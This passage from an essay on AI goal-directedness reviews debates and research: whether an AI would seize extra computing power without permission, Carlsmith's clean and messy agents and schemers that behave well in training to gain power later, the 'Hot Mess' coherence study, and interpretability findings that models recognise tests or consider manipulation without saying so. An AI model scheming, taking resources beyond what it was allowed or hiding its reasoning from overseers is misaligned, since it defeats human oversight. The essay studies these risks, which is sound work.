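Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott disagree mainly about that third step. MacDermott distinguishes a system that pursues one fixed goal in every context from one that can pursue goals but whose goals depend on the context. He thinks high capability implies only the ability to pursue goals, and that a system with a fixed goal is far more obviously dangerous. Gillen thinks context-dependent goals are unstable, because a system that reflects on them will change them.

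In their example, an AI spends six months on a research project and needs more computing power. It could work with what it has, or try to get more without permission. Both agree that the project takes some goal-directedness, since the AI has to set objectives, break them into smaller ones and revise them when experiments fail. They disagree about whether the same ability would lead it to seek more computing power without permission.

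MacDermott thinks an AI that learned from records of human work might combine human tactics in new ways but never consider seizing resources, such as computers, if that was not among those tactics. In his view, the AI could know how to seize them and still not use that knowledge in its planning, even without a list of forbidden moves. Similarly, it might choose chess moves by looking ahead but tell jokes by repeating old ones.

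Gillen accepts this for weak systems but expects it to become less true as systems become more general. Researchers constantly notice gaps in their knowledge, fill them and use what they learn in their plans. An AI that makes real discoveries must have learned this pattern across thousands of situations. Gillen would find it strange if the pattern then failed when the AI considered how to get more computing power, since that problem resembles many others in research.

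MacDermott replies that systems often become more capable by storing the results of more kinds of computation, without searching any more. Practice at board games seems to improve both stored knowledge and search, so human expertise doesn't settle the question.

MacDermott offers three thought experiments to show that something other than a goal can shape what a competent planner does:

- Developers train an AI to answer "blah" whenever a prompt contains that word, and otherwise to act as a capable agent. MacDermott is more than 80 per cent confident that it would usually learn a simple rule for those prompts, and would not plan how to say "blah". Gillen came to agree about a single word, but not about longer stretches of behaviour.
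- They train it never to use the letter *g* in its written reasoning. It would often find synonyms, but it might also drift away from methods with names like "graph aggregation", although it had no goal of avoiding them.
- They train it to favour the research style of one particular scientist. It might then overlook good strategies that another AI would have tried.

Gillen agrees that training can instil influences of this kind, but doubts they would last. An AI with a narrow research style might read other people's work for six months, notice that it rarely had certain kinds of ideas itself, and practise having them. If training had changed its goals instead, it might keep the style even after noticing which ideas it was missing. He thinks nobody could be confident from behaviour alone which of many possible changes the training had made.

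Gillen's argument seems stronger for restraints that often get in the way of the task, because the AI will have many chances to notice them, while MacDermott's seems stronger for those that rarely do. Human behavior gives some support to both, since people abandon habits that obviously hold them back but can keep unexamined ones for years.

One reader of the dialogue hoped that an AI could reflect enough to be useful but not enough to question its restraints. The reader's example was an accountant who works for the Nazis and thinks only about accounting. Gillen was unconvinced, because solving hard problems involves failing and reconsidering one's strategy. The reader accepted that the example was weak but suggested that developers might block only the highest level of reconsideration. Gillen thought this was possible in principle, but that the block would have to last through six months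 of work on a very hard problem while hindering the solution.

### Clean and messy agents

Carlsmith, in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, asks how separate a mind's goals are from the rest of it. In a *clean* agent, an all-purpose engine pursues whatever goal occupies a slot, and would pursue a different one equally well. In a *messy* agent, goal-directed behaviour comes from a mix of impulses, desires and rules of thumb that particular situations activate, so the agent's goals are hard to separate from its skills. Carlsmith says he isn't fully clear on the distinction. He treats it as a matter of degree and suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle. They can often do a decent job of a task they have never tried, but they also grab a cookie when they pass the jar, even if they hadn't wanted one before.

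A messy agent can be very good at what it does, and a mind with limited resources can become more competent without becoming less messy. For example, a bond trader with the right instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, though those instincts might mislead her if she moved to cryptocurrency.

In another of Carlsmith's examples, two equally able people apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the job so he can donate his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or money but enjoys the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob will hesitate to push the animals into their cages and his horror will distract him. Bob's values affect his skills, so he can't apply his full ability to every job that serves his goal.

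The answer bears on whether an AI could be a *schemer*, which behaves well in training only to gain power later. A schemer has to calculate that good behaviour serves this aim and be ready to stop behaving well when it doesn't. Carlsmith thinks this may require a cleaner agent than ordinary helpfulness does. If people are fairly messy agents, the human case gives less reason to expect schemers than the executive hypothesis alone would suggest. But Carlsmith points out that messy agents can seek power too, as people do.

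In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Alexander conjectures that a planner develops on top of older reflexes, which suggests that the balance between them could also change during training. He thinks that developers will probably build single-minded AIs eventually, but that AIs with weakness of will may come first. In such an AI, a reflex would sometimes override the planner, and whether that was good would depend on which of the two was the source of restraint. Alexander expects further training to give the planner more control. If he is right, an AI's early good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave later.

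### Does capability bring coherence?

In his 2023 essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein questioned whether greater intelligence makes an agent single-minded. He observed that people seem to be the most intelligent creatures on the planet, yet they pursue inconsistent goals and sabotage themselves. He proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

To test this, he recruited 14 scientists he knew. Some of them listed 60 entities, including animals, well-known people, organisations and AI models. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the more intelligent the first group judged an entity to be, the less coherent the second group tended to judge it.

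Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment. He noted that the raters disagreed widely about coherence and may have judged a crow less coherent than a sea anemone only because they understood fewer of the crow's actions. He added that an agent can become more effective even as it becomes less coherent, because its effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the share of that capability it applies coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 30 units while the share falls from 80 to 50 per cent, effectiveness rises from 8 to 15.

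Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers, and the work came out of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. They generally gave an AI model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. The researchers define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where its mistakes show no consistent direction.

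Part of their study used programming tasks, where tests check whether the code works. For a single test that a model's code passes in a fraction *p* of attempts, the error is 1 − *p*, bias² is (1 − *p*)² and variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Error-incoherence, which is variance divided by error, is therefore *p*.

| Attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
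| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Nine in ten | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

So a model can become more "incoherent" in this sense just by failing less often.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the Qwen3 model, all from 2025. They used 500 programming tasks, multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objectives. In all settings, error-incoherence was higher on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

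That might have been only because longer tasks are harder, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task, split at the median length. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally successful. This is the paper's most convincing result, but it doesn't show that length causes incoherence. A model may reason for longer because its reasoning has already become confused.

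The results for model size are mixed. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers call this trend noisy. They also trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters (adjustable numbers), to imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, meaning that they learned where to go faster than they learned to get there reliably, which is a little like weakness of will.

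Averaging several answers to the same question divides the variance by the number of answers. Suppose bias² is 0.2 and variance is 0.3, so that error-incoherence is 60 per cent. If a model averages ten answers, variance falls to 0.03 and error-incoherence to 13 per cent. But an agent that acts in the world often can't go back and try again, just as Ruth couldn't send the contractor ten replies for him to average.

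*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by RobertM, argues that coherence stayed the same or rose with model size in most of the paper's experiments. RobertM also objects that the paper's definition of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. If a model's variance is 0.001 and its bias is 0.000001, it counts as highly incoherent because nearly all its error is variance, but it makes so few errors that this label is no reassurance about what it might do. A broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. The small networks had high bias because they lacked ability, so their bias is weak evidence about an AI with the wrong goal.

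In reply, the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that they had overstated some implications. They had studied only whether a model's errors are consistent across attempts, so the revised paper calls its measure "error-incoherence." *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments would not establish the paper's conclusion even if its definition were sound. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the result about length but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

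RobertM seems right about the definition, and the problem is serious for anyone comparing AI with people. Ruth is coherent if her choices over four years serve the same aims, whereas error-incoherence compares separate attempts at one task. Suppose thirty copies of Ruth left school on the same day, and ten trained as engineers, ten as nurses and ten as musicians, all with complete devotion. Their careers would vary widely, but each copy would be coherent. A single planner that served whichever goal happened to be active could produce this result as easily as a set of subsystems could.

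The study also measures how models fail, whereas Gillen's argument is about an AI that succeeds at original research. The study gives some reason to doubt that current training reliably produces one fixed aim, but it can't show whether an executive or many subsystems would produce that success.

### A workspace in a language model

Looking inside a model may tell us more. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a language model contains something like a global workspace. To find internal patterns that a model is ready to put into words, they estimated which pattern makes the model more likely to produce each word in its vocabulary, now or later, averaging over a thousand texts. When they told Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the patterns for "halfway" and "done"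 became active as it counted, though neither word was in the instruction or the answer.

When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model could still write fluently and make sense of its input but struggled with more complex reasoning. In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the matching patterns largely undid the improvement. This resembles the account of the Stroop task in which a goal affects what a person does as long as the goal stays active.

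The finding doesn't show what controls the workspace. A planner might select its contents, or patterns might compete to enter it, and the researchers did see some competition. Control was also imperfect. When a model failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have, the pattern for "damn" sometimes appeared. The result also doesn't show that the workspace keeps one aim active throughout a long task, as an executive would have to.

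Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found the whole structure that workspace theory attributes to the brain. The model has no obviously separate processors, and it broadcasts information in a single pass through the network, while the theory relies on signals travelling back and forth. Anthropic invited several outside experts to comment, including Dehaene and Naccache, two of the scientists who developed the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that they held several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers and that the report changed partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is not entirely detached from the research.

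### Where the comparison may fail

The answer for humans might not apply to machines, partly because developers don't train AI the way evolution shaped people. In an essay on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Carlsmith points out that evolution could not have made our ancestors care about spreading their genes as such, because they had no concept of it. Language models, by contrast, learn from vast amounts of human writing early in training, so they acquire concepts such as honesty before developers finish shaping their behaviour. Carlsmith thinks this makes these concepts more likely to shape the models' motives, though he accepts that a system can understand honesty without caring about it.

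He also thinks a safe AI mainly needs motives to reject certain actions, and that these motives can work even if they are somewhat strange. Image classifiers make mistakes no person would make, but they may still be reliable enough to use. If so, developers could tolerate a fairly messy agent, provided its restraints held. Carlsmith acknowledges a concern close to Gillen's, that an AI with some long-term aim might look for the nearest strategy its restraints don't rule out.

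Language models also lack evolved drives such as hunger or a wish for status, so a planner inside one would have fewer built-in urges to override, but also fewer built-in motives to keep it steady. The model might still pick up something similar from text written by people who have these drives. Carlsmith notes that some of the troubling behaviour in current models could reflect an acquired drive towards power or survival.

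Finally, many AI agents plan by writing out their reasoning before they act. Gillen thinks this may make their planning more robust, but says the written reasoning amounts to another algorithm running on top of the language model, so we can't assume it will generalise as the model does. Written plans also let an agent reread its goal at every step, whereas a person can lose track of a goal, as Ruth did with her degree until a timetable or a classmate reminded her.

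Developers can read such plans too, and train the agent to write different ones. But a written plan may leave things out. Gurnee and colleagues found internal signs that a model had recognised a test, or was considering manipulation, even when its written output didn't mention it. If developers train only the written plan, the agent may write better plans without behaving any better.
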